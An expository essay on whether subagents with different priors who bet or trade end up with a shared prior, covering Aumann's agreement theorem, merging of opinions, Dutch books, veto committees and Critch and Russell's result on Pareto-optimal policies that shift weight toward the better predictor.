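# Betting and trading among subagents with different priors, and whether it leads to one shared prior

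## Composite agents, differing priors and three meanings of a shared prior

A composite agent has several parts, each with its own view of the world, that together produce a single course of action. In a committee, for example, the members disagree about the facts or about what they want, but the committee still issues one decision. People describe a single mind in much the same way. One part of someone expects a new job to go well, another part expects a disaster, and the person has to either take the job or stay put. Decision theorists and economists model such parts as subagents, which are reasoners that each have their own probabilities, and perhaps their own goals, but have to act through one shared policy.

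Subagents that assign different probabilities to the same event can bet with each other. Committee members can bet money, while parts of a mind would have to bet something like influence over later decisions. In both cases the better predictor tends to gain at the worse one's expense, so the whole agent might end up with a single opinion. Whether it does is hard to assess because "a single opinion" can mean at least three different outcomes, one of which can happen without any betting.

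### Priors, scores and side bets

Ana and Ben are the whole committee of a village fair, and they have to decide whether to hire a marquee. Before looking at any forecast, Ana puts the probability of rain at 0.2 and Ben puts it at 0.6. These are their priors: the probabilities each holds before the evidence under discussion arrives. Then the evening forecast is for rain. Both know the forecaster's record, which is that a rain forecast precedes 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Those two percentages are likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior:

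P(rain | forecast) = P(forecast | rain) × P(rain) / P(forecast)

For Ana this comes to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5, and for Ben to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. Equivalently, the forecast multiplies anyone's odds on rain by four, so Ana's go from 1:4 to 1:1 and Ben's from 3:2 to 6:1. They interpret the evidence in the same way but still disagree because they started with different priors.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what then happened, and scores nearer zero are better. With their priors, Ben scores −0.51 on a wet day and −0.92 on a dry day, while Ana scores −1.61 and −0.22. If 60% of such days are wet, Ben averages −0.67 and Ana −1.05. The gap of 0.38 is the relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to Ana's, which is the expected log-score loss from using her probabilities when Ben's are true. In general, relative entropy is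 the sum, over outcomes, of p log(p/q), where p is the true distribution and q is the one in use.

An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for one party without being worse for another, with each party judging by its own probabilities and utilities. Before the forecast, it is not Pareto optimal for Ana and Ben to have no bet. Suppose Ana sells Ben a ticket for £4 that pays £10 if it rains. Ben expects to gain 0.6 × £10 − £4 = £2, and Ana expects to gain £4 − 0.2 × £10 = £2, although this side bet only moves money between them. If both value money linearly, they will want to raise the stakes until one of them could lose everything. If they dislike risk, they will usually stop sooner.

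### Why a common prior removes the reason to bet

The ticket sells only because the priors differ; a difference in information alone would not be enough. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those probabilities are equal. In his illustration, two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and each privately sees one toss, one of them heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the idea to trade. Their traders are risk averse, start from a Pareto-optimal allocation and agree on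 how to interpret new signals. When they then receive private information, any trade they commonly know to be acceptable to all of them leaves none of them better off. The only remaining motive for trading is to win at someone else's expense, so the other side's willingness to accept is evidence that the bet is a bad one.

Milgrom and Stokey's traders may hold different priors, as long as they have already made the trades those priors call for. So Ana and Ben, who agree about the forecaster's record, have no reason to make a new bet when the forecast comes if they have already placed every bet they wanted. They placed those earlier bets because their priors differ. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a short proof that, when there are finitely many possible states, a common prior exists if and only if there is no bet for which it is always common knowledge that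 everyone expects to gain.

*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four unstated assumptions in the proof of Aumann's result, including that the parties have common knowledge of which prior they share and that each updates on it by Bayes' rule. A more basic obstacle for subagents is that they may have no private information to exchange. Parts of one agent often see the same observations, so any disagreement that remains between them is in their priors.

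Aumann cites John Harsanyi's view that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* examines a related argument by the economist Robin Hanson, that an agent should treat the way it got its prior as evidence. If a randomly inherited gene made one sibling an optimist, then on Hanson's view that sibling cannot both accept this and stay optimistic. Wei Dai objects with the example of a robot whose programmer flipped a coin to decide whether it would believe that coins land heads two thirds or one third of the time. The robot breaks no law of probability, and it has no motive to correct itself. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot, but concedes that nobody has said how it should get from its present beliefs to better ones. That seems right.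 An arbitrary origin is some reason to want the parts' priors reconciled, but it supplies no procedure for doing so, whereas betting is at least a candidate procedure.

### Three ways to end with one prior

Suppose Ana and Ben keep betting at every fair. Someone who predicts that the committee will end with one prior might mean a takeover, in which one subagent gains all the influence. If Ben wins everything, decisions about the fair follow his opinion alone, even though Ana hasn't changed her mind. The surviving prior may not be accurate, because it only has to do better than the others in the committee.

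Or they might mean that the committee acts as if it held a single mixture prior, the average of its members' priors weighted by their influence. With equal influence, the committee treats rain as 40% likely, though neither member believes that number. The members still disagree, but an observer who saw only the committee's choices would take it for a single Bayesian.

One odd feature of the mixture, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), is that it can make two events dependent even when every member considers them independent. Suppose one member gives rain a probability of 1/3 on Saturday and 1/3 on Sunday, another gives it 2/3 on each day, and both consider the two days independent. The equal mixture gives 1/2 to each day, so independence would require 1/4 for rain on both, but the mixture gives 5/18. After a wet Saturday, its probability for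 a wet Sunday rises from 1/2 to 5/9, because the rain is evidence for the member who gave it 2/3. The mixture therefore behaves more like uncertainty about which member to believe than like a third opinion halfway between them.

Averaging the members' probabilities also doesn't settle what to do when they want different things. The encyclopedia cites a 1989 theorem of Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish that if members differ in both probabilities and utilities, no single probability-and-utility pair, other than a member's own, respects every preference they all share. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) avoid this problem by letting the weights on the parties' goals shift towards whichever party predicts better. In an internal market, each subagent's wealth can serve as its weight in the mixture.

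*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies another way to blend opinions, in which the composite averages the logarithms of its members' probabilities and then rescales. Each member values an outcome by the log of the probability it gave that outcome, and benefits if this value is higher in expectation under the blend than under its own distribution. With only two possible outcomes, two members who disagree can never both benefit. Ana leans towards dry, so she would gain only if the blend gave dry a higher probability than she does. Ben leans towards rain and would gain only if the blend gave rain a higher probability than he does. The blend lies between their views, so both lose. With three or more outcomes, some sets of beliefs have blends that benefit every member.

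The remaining possibility is that the subagents' own predictions converge as evidence accumulates, which probability theorists call merging of opinions. This is the only one of the three in which Ana and Ben come to agree.

### When opinions merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central theorem in 1962. Suppose two parties have priors P and Q over infinite sequences of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if P gives positive probability to every event that Q does. Both parties see the same first n observations and update by Bayes' rule. Let d be the largest difference between their updated probabilities for any event, including events about the infinite future. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d tends to zero as n grows, with Q-probability one. If the condition holds in both directions, each party is certain in advance that they will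 come to agree.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* works through a case where it holds. A sceptic and an optimist watch the same coin. The sceptic's prior over the coin's bias gives the first toss a 1/9 probability of heads, and the optimist's gives it 8/9. Neither rules out any range of biases. After n tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss differ by exactly 7/(n + 9), which is 0.1 after 61 tosses and about 0.01 after 600. Agreement about the whole future comes more slowly. In a simulated run with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, d fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses. The theorem doesn't cover a coin with one fixed bias, because both priors give any exact bias probability zero, but a different theorem covers that run. In 80 further runs, with the bias drawn from the sceptic's prior, d still averaged 0.30 after 2,000 tosses.

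Absolute continuity fails if the sceptic is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the optimist is certain of 75%. No number of tosses changes either view, so their predictions for the next toss stay 0.45 apart. d also stays at 1, its maximum, because each is sure of a long-run frequency that the other is sure will not occur. Both consider every finite run of heads and tails possible, so neither ever sees anything they had ruled out. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, describes this state as polarisation, and also cites Kalai and Lehrer's 1994 proof of a converse, that opinions merge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense only if absolute continuity holds. The condition is therefore both necessary and sufficient for merging this strong.

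Beliefs can fail to merge even without certainty. QuantEcon compares two forecasters whose fixed predictions of a noisy quantity differ by 2/√m on day m. Their daily predictions converge, but their beliefs never merge in the strong sense, because the small differences add up to a permanent disagreement about the whole sequence. Their beliefs do merge if the gap shrinks like 2/m. The weaker convergence of daily predictions may be all that matters for an agent that acts only on near-term predictions.

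Merging and takeover can each happen without the other. With the two open-minded coin watchers, the optimist's prior predicts the 65% coin better, but the probability it gives the observed tosses settles at about 76 times the probability the sceptic's prior gives them. If the two started with equal influence, and influence shifted in proportion to predictive success, the sceptic would keep about 1/77 of it for good. With the two dogmatists, if the coin really lands heads 75% of the time, the optimist's lead in log score grows without limit, so the sceptic could lose all influence without changing any opinion.

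Zaffora Blando points out that each component of a mixture prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture, as long as every weight is positive. By Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem, each subagent should therefore expect the mixture's predictions to converge to that subagent's predictions. Ana and Ben can both expect this, but if they are dogmatists, at most one of them can be right.

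Opinions merge when people share evidence and their priors do not exclude too much. People who never bet will merge just as fast, so agreement among the parts of an agent is weak evidence that they traded. In the dogmatists' case, trading redistributes money without changing anyone's opinion.

### A lasting spread

Alternatively, the disagreement may last, with every subagent keeping some influence and the agent never acting on a single probability function. Philosophers can describe this state as an imprecise credence, which is a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests picturing the set as a committee, with one member for each function. The fair committee's credence in rain is then the whole range from 0.2 to 0.6, or at least its two endpoints. Each member updates by Bayes' rule, so after the forecast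 the range runs from 0.5 to about 0.86.

Ana and Ben could hold these same opinions under a mixture prior, but the committee would act differently. With a mixture prior of 0.4, it buys the £10 rain ticket from an outsider at any price below £4 and sells it at any price above £4. A committee that acts only when both members approve buys below £2, sells above £6, and does nothing in between.

The case for keeping a spread of probabilities is that a single number discards information. Many Bayesians assign 0.5 to heads both for a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and for a coin nobody has ever tossed. With a set of probabilities, an agent can assign 0.5 to the familiar coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 to the unknown one. But an agent who starts with the full range can't learn about the coin, because the range stays at 0 to 1 whatever the evidence. A spread can also cost the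 agent money. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one that loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and another that does the reverse. Taking both yields 5 for certain, yet an agent with the full range of credences may see nothing wrong with declining each in turn. Elga concluded that credences should be precise. Critics replied that some decision rules for imprecise credences do forbid declining both, and Elga conceded the point in an erratum. Others defend rules that permit declining both.

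Whether a capable agent would keep a spread affects what one can predict about it. If internal trade reliably removes spreads, one probability function and one utility function should describe a capable agent well, however divided it was at first. If spreads last, such an agent may refuse both sides of a bet, leave some options unranked, or plan for the worst of several models. Some researchers deliberately build agents that plan for the worst model. For example, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements planning by the lowest expected value over a range of models.

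Subagents might also never start trading if each holds a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Sharing Beliefs* (Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues, 1999) considers risk-averse agents who each hold a set of priors and judge a bet by its worst expected value over that set. If their total wealth is the same whatever happens, these agents gain nothing by betting with one another as long as their sets share at least one prior. Suppose Ana's probability for rain runs from 0.2 to 0.45 and Ben's from 0.4 to 0.6. Ben will pay at most £4 for the ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and Ana wants at least £4.50. They don't trade, so neither gains influence over the other, even though they disagree about the weather.

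## Whether an outsider can exploit parts that disagree

Subagents who each hold a single probability have a reason to bet with each other, and if they don't bet, an outsider can take the gains instead. Suppose a committee has two members, A and B, who both pay for bets out of the committee's cash box. A gives rain a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.3. A bookmaker sells A a ticket for $0.75 that pays $1 if it rains, and sells B a ticket for $0.65 that pays $1 if it stays dry. A thinks the first ticket is worth $0.80 and B thinks the second is worth $0.70, so each expects to gain $0.05. The bookmaker collects $1.40 and pays out exactly $1 whatever the weather, so the committee is certain to lose $0.40.

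This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to whoever takes them but together lose money however things turn out. The bookmaker needs no opinion about rain. A and B would pay at most $0.80 and $0.70 for their tickets, and he pays out $1 either way, so he can make at most $0.50, the gap between their probabilities of rain.

A and B could have bet with each other instead. If B sells A the rain ticket for $0.55, A expects to gain 0.80 − 0.55 = $0.25, B expects to gain 0.55 − 0.30 = $0.25, and the money stays in the committee. At any price between $0.30 and $0.80, both expect to gain, and their expected gains add up to $0.50. The bookmaker kept $0.40 of that and left each of them an expected gain of $0.05.

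One bet between A and B doesn't stop the bookmaker from exploiting them, because A still thinks rain is 80% likely and would pay him $0.75 for another ticket. To be safe, either B must keep offering A tickets at $0.55, or the two must bet so much that neither wants to bet more at the bookmaker's prices. In both cases the committee has one internal price for rain, and it buys from outsiders only below that price and sells only above it.

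### From exploitation to a single price

The claim that subagents will settle on a single price follows from this example only if they share the same money, they accept or refuse bets separately, some outsider can see and trade at both of their prices, and no other remedy is better.

If A and B bet with their own money, it's hard to say who is harmed. On a wet day A gains $0.25 and B loses $0.65, and on a dry day A loses $0.75 and B gains $0.35. Neither is certain to lose, and each took the bet gladly. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, discusses the philosopher David Christensen's version, in which a bookmaker bets with a husband and wife. The bookmaker's sure gain is a sure loss for both of them only if they have something like joint finances. Christensen also denies that the loss shows either of them to be irrational, since they may reasonably have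 different priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that even for a single person, the theorem doesn't establish what exactly is wrong with facing a sure loss. With separate money, one can still object that A and B each expected $0.05 from a stranger when they could have expected $0.25 from each other, but that counts as a loss only if gains measured by each party's own beliefs are worth having.

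When A and B share a cash box, each thinks the purchases leave them worse off. A thinks B's dry ticket is worth $0.20, so in A's view B has wasted $0.45 of the committee's money. B thinks the same about A's rain ticket. The table shows how much each expects the cash box to gain or lose.

| | B buys the dry ticket | B declines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A buys the rain ticket | A: −$0.40, B: −$0.40 | A: +$0.05, B: −$0.45 |
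| A declines | A: −$0.45, B: +$0.05 | A: $0, B: $0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A expects the box to hold $0.05 more if A buys, and B reasons the same way. So both buy, although both would prefer that neither had. A prisoner's dilemma usually arises because the players want different things, but A and B both want a fuller cash box and differ only in their probabilities, so learning what the other will do doesn't help them.

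Sharing one box of money also causes a problem for the remedy of having A and B bet with each other. If they care only about the total in the box, neither values the $0.25 it expects to win, because a bet between them leaves the total unchanged. Each needs something of its own to win, such as an account within the box or more control over how the committee spends its money later. A would want that control because A thinks its own decisions will fill the box faster than B's. So the members must share enough that an outsider's profit hurts them all, while each keeps enough of its own at stake to have a reason to bet.

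### Deciding separately

The bookmaker also relies on A and B making their decisions separately. In *Bets on Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) asked whether a bookmaker could exploit people who decide separately but start from the same prior. Three people share a purse, and each can bet from it without asking the others. In the dark, each puts on a hat that is black or white depending on a fair coin toss. The probability that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so the group is willing to pay the bookmaker $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if the colours differ. When the lights come on, each person sees the other two hats but not their own. At least one person must see two hats of the same colour, and that person now gives the ticket a 1/2 chance of paying. The bookmaker offers to buy an identical ticket for $2. If anyone accepts, he has made $1 for certain.

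Suppose Alice sees two matching hats. If her own hat is different, the other two each see one black hat and one white one, so they know the ticket will pay and won't sell. If her hat matches, they also see two matching hats. Suppose they would both sell in that case. Then the group gets its $2 profit without her, and her offer makes a difference only if her hat is different, when it loses the group $2. By her probabilities, staying back raises the group's expected gain from zero to $1. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that the members can all stay back in equilibrium, even allowing for small mistakes, so the bookmaker can't count on finding a seller. Their earlier paper, *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (2009), reached the same conclusion, both for players who bet for themselves and for players who bet for the group. They conclude that people will not always bet at the odds that match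 their degrees of belief.

Alice escapes the Dutch book by being cautious, because other people might take the same side of the bet. In Christensen's couple, only one person could be on each side, so that caution doesn't help, and Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that the Dutch book works. A and B are in the same position as the couple. I think this means different priors are more dangerous here than different information. One puzzle about hats can't establish that in general, but the idea fits Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade result, in which other people's willingness to bet is itself evidence.

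A and B could also protect themselves by deciding on the two tickets together. A treasurer who saw both tickets would notice that the committee was about to pay $1.40 for a certain $1, and could refuse without any view about the weather. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that this holds generally for Dutch books and for money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent with cyclic preferences worse off. If an agent is competent at logic and arithmetic and prefers more to less, a bookmaker can exploit it only if it makes its decisions one by one. On his view, Dutch books support only the conditional advice that an agent should keep its probabilities coherent if it is going to make decisions separately.

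A committee can easily decide together on offers that arrive at the same time, but this can be hard when they arrive at different times. Suppose A runs the committee on Monday and buys the rain ticket for $0.75, and B runs it on Tuesday and sells the ticket back for $0.35. The committee has again lost $0.40. To prevent this, Monday's decision would have to bind Tuesday's. Rabinowicz therefore finds arguments about sequences of bets more compelling than arguments about simultaneous ones, and he denies that knowing the schedule of offers in advance is enough to protect an agent that still decides on each one separately. A single internal price seems like a simple substitute for a treasurer, since each member only has to compare an offer with that price.

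### Who the outsider is

To exploit parts that disagree, an outsider has to deal with them separately or at different times. This is realistic for a committee whose members can each spend money independently. It's less realistic for a mind, whose parts act through one body, although a person whose mood changes from Monday to Tuesday is exposed in much the same way.

Finding out the prices is easier, because the bookmaker can offer tickets at various prices and see who buys. But Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that for him to win without knowing more than the members do, the members must also know about their disagreement. Members who know that much could have bet with each other before he arrived. If no such outsider turns up, the sure loss never happens, and A and B miss only the gain from betting with each other. Logical induction uses a weaker standard, which requires protection only against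 traders whose strategies a computer could carry out.

Even when all of this holds, the Dutch book doesn't determine which price the committee should choose. If the committee bought and sold rain tickets at $0.95, no bookmaker could guarantee himself a profit, though both members would think the committee was overpaying. The Dutch book also doesn't prove that the members ought to agree. Bovens and Rabinowicz imagine someone who believes that the right degree of belief in a logical truth is 0.9. That person could correctly point out that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who sets it at 0.95, but the right degree of belief is still 1.

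### Committees that require consent

The most serious alternative to a single price is a veto, like the one that would keep the fair committee from betting at prices between £2 and £6. Here B vetoes the $0.75 rain ticket and A vetoes the $0.65 dry ticket, so the committee buys neither. It makes no bet at any price for rain between $0.30 and $0.80. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

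This safety also means that the committee can turn down a sure gain, as in Elga's pair of coin bets. If an outsider offers a rain ticket and a dry ticket for $0.40 each and the members vote on them separately, B vetoes the rain ticket and A vetoes the dry ticket, so the committee misses a certain profit of $0.20. With an internal price of $0.55 for rain, and so $0.45 for dry, it would have bought both.

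John Wentworth once thought that committees whose members each hold a veto were a good model of agents in general. As Wentworth and Lorell (2023) recount in *Why Not Subagents?*, his earlier essay *Why Subagents?* argued that a market of utility-maximising traders can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function of its own, because what it will accept depends on its history. He also argued that any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as such a committee of utility maximisers. Nate Soares talked him out of part of this. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares's account of their conversation, centres on the difference between never losing money for certain and never passing up a certain gain. Suppose Alice and Bob form a market that can make two trades. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In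 the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accept both and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up one pepper richer. Soares thinks sufficiently capable participants will find a way to do this.

*Why Not Subagents?* uses this point to argue that veto committees tend to give up their incomplete preferences. John and David have to share a pizza. John's utilities are 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy, and David's are 1, 2 and 3 in the same order. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto.

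Suppose David and John have a 50% chance of starting with mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 50% chance of starting with anchovy and being offered pepperoni. The contract raises David's expected utility from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2. If the chances are instead 25% and 75%, a full contract makes David worse off because he gives way too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/3 and John always gives up his, the chance of anchovy stays the same, and the 25% chance of mushroom becomes a 25% chance of pepperoni, which they both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the committee can gain from this kind of contract as long as it ranks one option above another and can't compare some third option with either, and that the only stable outcome is therefore for it to become a utility maximiser.

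Wentworth and Lorell list several gaps in the argument. One that matters a lot here is the assumption that John and David agree about which offers are likely. Suppose John thinks there is a 50% chance of starting with mushroom and David thinks it is 10%. Then David will sign only if he gives up his veto less than about 0.22 times as often as John does, while John wants him to give it up more than half as often, so no contract of this form suits both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, without developing the idea, that bets or insurance might rescue the argument, since people with different beliefs can make new kinds of contract.

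### Replies to the contracting argument

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, rejects the claim that incomplete preferences lead an agent to do worse by its own standards. His agent looks ahead and compares whole plans. It rules out any plan that is worse than another and may choose any of the rest. But it doesn't switch to a plan that was worse than some alternative at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. If John and David have mushroom, and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni, they make both swaps without having to decide how much they like anchovy.

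Petersen argues that choosing a whole plan at the start doesn't amount to completing one's preferences, because what an agent does is different from what its preferences require. If a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but going to the water would have been equally acceptable. He also shows that when an agent can't foresee its options, it will always leave some of them unranked, however many choices it makes.

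Other philosophers disagree about whether this kind of planning is reasonable. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley argues that someone who can't compare two options, such as a scuba diving holiday and a safari, can still choose rationally over time. Johan Gustafsson objects to a related policy of Elliott Thornley's, under which an agent refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down. Gustafsson says that once the earlier option is gone, it gives the agent no reason to refuse what is left. The dispute matters to Thornley because he has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they will be willing to shut down, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument threatens that proposal.

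I think Petersen is right that incomplete preferences needn't leave an agent worse off, at least if it can plan ahead. But this is a weaker defense of a committee whose members disagree about the weather. Petersen's proofs assume precise beliefs, so they cover a committee whose members agree about the facts but want different things, whereas A and B want the same things but disagree about the facts. A and B also have money to bet with, which John and David lack. There is no obvious way to trade a small amount of anchovy against a small chance of pepperoni, but whenever A and B value a rain ticket differently, there is a price at which both would like to trade it.

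The parts of an agent may not be capable of making such trades. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth remarks that the argument won't lead the pancreas and the thalamus to start making side deals over energy. Soares grants that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding guaranteed losses. So the argument better describes what capable subagents would do than how the parts of a human behave.

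### One price and several beliefs

If A and B trade, they can reach a single price without either of them changing their mind. Suppose each has $100 and values money by its logarithm, so that an extra dollar matters less the more they have. At $0.55, A wants to buy about 101 rain tickets, and B wants to sell the same number. After that trade, A will have about $145 if it rains and $44 if it doesn't, and B will have about $55 and $156. A still believes that rain is 80% likely, but would have so much more money if it rains that another ticket is worth only $0.55. B still believes that rain is 30% likely, but would have so much less money if it rains that another ticket is worth $0.55 to B as well. The bookmaker can then no longer sell to either of them at his old prices.

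Both members approved of this trade, so a committee with a veto could make it too. Its range of inaction, which ran from $0.30 to $0.80, would then shrink to a single price, even though the members still had the veto. So the veto doesn't seem to me a lasting alternative when the members can bet freely.

Where its premises hold, exploitation pushes a composite agent towards trading at a single price. That is much weaker than every part holding the same belief, and the price needn't be an average of the parts' beliefs. Nau and McCardle (1991) use what economists call risk-neutral probabilities, which can be interpreted as probabilities multiplied by marginal utilities (the value of an extra dollar in each outcome). For A, an extra dollar is worth 1/145 on a wet day and 1/44 on a dry one. Multiplying these by A's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, gives a ratio of about 55 to 45, and the same calculation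 for B gives the same ratio. Nau and McCardle's *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* extends the ban on sure losses to the players of a game taken together, and derives a weakened form of the common prior assumption from it.

The price of a bet can differ from everyone's beliefs even when the members agree. Suppose A and B both think rain is 50% likely, but the committee will have $100 on a wet day and $200 on a dry one. If they split the money equally and value it by its logarithm, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to each of them on a wet day, so a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth about $0.67. An outsider who read that price as a probability would wrongly conclude that the committee thinks rain is about 67% likely.

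## Pareto-optimal policies that shift weight toward the better predictor

The subagents of a composite agent may have nothing of their own to stake and may want different things, but they can still bet by agreeing on a policy for the whole agent that favours one of them if an event happens and another if it doesn't. *Servant of Many Masters*, by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, shows that for such a policy to be Pareto optimal, the weight it gives each party must grow or shrink in proportion to the probability that party assigned to what the agent has since observed.

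### Fixed weights when everyone shares a prior

The starting point is an older theorem about people who agree on the probabilities, which Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used to defend utilitarianism. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for lotteries, each of which gives a probability to every possible outcome. Each person ranks the lotteries by expected utility, and so does the group. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group must too, and if someone also finds it strictly better, the group must strictly prefer it. It follows that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For two people the sum is

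w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B

and the weights never change. The two can bargain over the weights once and then hand the sum to an agent, which maximises it like any other utility function. New evidence changes the agent's forecasts but has no effect on how much each person counts.

In Harsanyi's theorem, a lottery has the same probabilities for everyone, so people cannot disagree about the facts. Critch remarked in an interview with Filan (2020) that this assumption is implicit in the theorem.

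### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice thinks there is a 90% chance it will be red and a 10% chance it will be green, and Bob thinks the reverse. The robot will look at the cake and then either halve it or give all of it to one of them.

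If the robot always halves the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose they tell it to give a red cake to Alice and a green cake to Bob. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob expects the same. Both prefer this policy, although it makes the division depend on something that neither of them cares about. (Whoever is right about the colour, the two utilities now add up to 30 instead of 40, which is one reason to doubt that the bet is a real gain.)

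No fixed weighting produces this policy. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r be Bob's when the robot looks at the cake. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, halving it scores 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the cake's colour, so a fixed r leads to the same choice every time. The robot gives the whole cake to Bob if r is below 1/3, gives it to Alice if r is above 2/3, and halves it if r is in between.

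At the two boundary weights, the robot is indifferent between two actions and could use the colour to choose between them. At r = 2/3, those actions are halving the cake and giving it all to Alice. The robot could do one for red and the other for green, but it would never give Bob the whole cake, so Bob could expect 20 at most. At r = 1/3, Alice could likewise expect 20 at most. Every fixed weighting therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does.

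### Deriving the rule

The general result covers an agent that acts over a finite number of steps and observes something at each one. Its policy gives the probability of each action after every possible history of observations and actions. Alice and Bob each have their own model of the agent's situation. Each model describes the hidden states of the world, how actions change them, what the agent will observe in each state, and how good each whole sequence of states would be. Critch and Russell write each model as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for an agent that can't see the full state of the world. The two models must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, but can differ in everything else.

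Each policy gives a pair of numbers, Alice's expected utility by her own beliefs and Bob's by his. The agent can also toss a coin at the start and follow one policy or another for good, which gives any point on the line between their two pairs. The achievable pairs therefore form a convex polygon. At any Pareto-optimal point, one can draw a straight line that touches the polygon there and has the rest of it on one side. The slope of that line gives two weights, neither of them negative, such that the policy maximises

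w_A × E_A[U_A] + w_B × E_B[U_B]

where E_A is an expectation by Alice's beliefs and E_B an expectation by Bob's. For the cake, the corners of the polygon along its Pareto-optimal edge are as follows.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice's weight w_A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always give the cake to Alice | 30 | 0 | above 0.95 |
| Red to Alice, halve green | 29 | 18 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
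| Red to Alice, green to Bob | 27 | 27 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| Halve red, green to Bob | 18 | 29 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Always give the cake to Bob | 0 | 30 | below 0.05 |

Always halving gives the pair (20, 20), which lies inside the polygon, so no weight makes it optimal.

These weights are also fixed, but this doesn't contradict the earlier argument. They apply to whole policies, judged before the robot has seen anything, whereas r applied to single actions, judged after it had seen the cake. The two procedures are equivalent if everyone shares a prior. To show what happens when priors differ, *Servant of Many Masters* combines the two decision problems into one.

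Suppose someone tosses a coin before the robot starts and hides the result. With probability w_A the coin lands "Alice", the world works as Alice believes, and the robot's aim is to maximise her utility. With probability w_B it lands "Bob", and the same holds for Bob's beliefs and utility. The robot's expected utility in this combined problem equals the weighted sum above, so a Pareto-optimal policy for Alice and Bob is an optimal policy for a single agent facing the combined problem. The converse can fail when a weight is zero, because a robot that gives Bob no weight might waste cake that he could have had without making Alice worse off. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch's earlier paper on the theorem, avoids this problem by using a looser definition of Pareto optimality, which rules out a policy only if another policy is better for both parties.

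An agent in the combined problem can't see the coin, but it can learn about it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed "Alice" is proportional to w_A times the probability that Alice's model gave to the observations so far. At each step the agent should therefore choose the action that maximises

w_A × P_A(observations | actions) × E_A[U_A] + w_B × P_B(observations | actions) × E_B[U_B]

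where the expectations now take account of the history so far, the action under consideration and the rest of the policy. This is the theorem. It holds for any number of parties, with one term for each.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake shifts the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If half a cake were worth 28 to each of them, the robot would halve the cake instead. In both cases, the shifted weights lead the robot to do what Alice and Bob would have agreed to beforehand, since each would prefer a bet worth 27 to a certain 20, but not to a certain 28.

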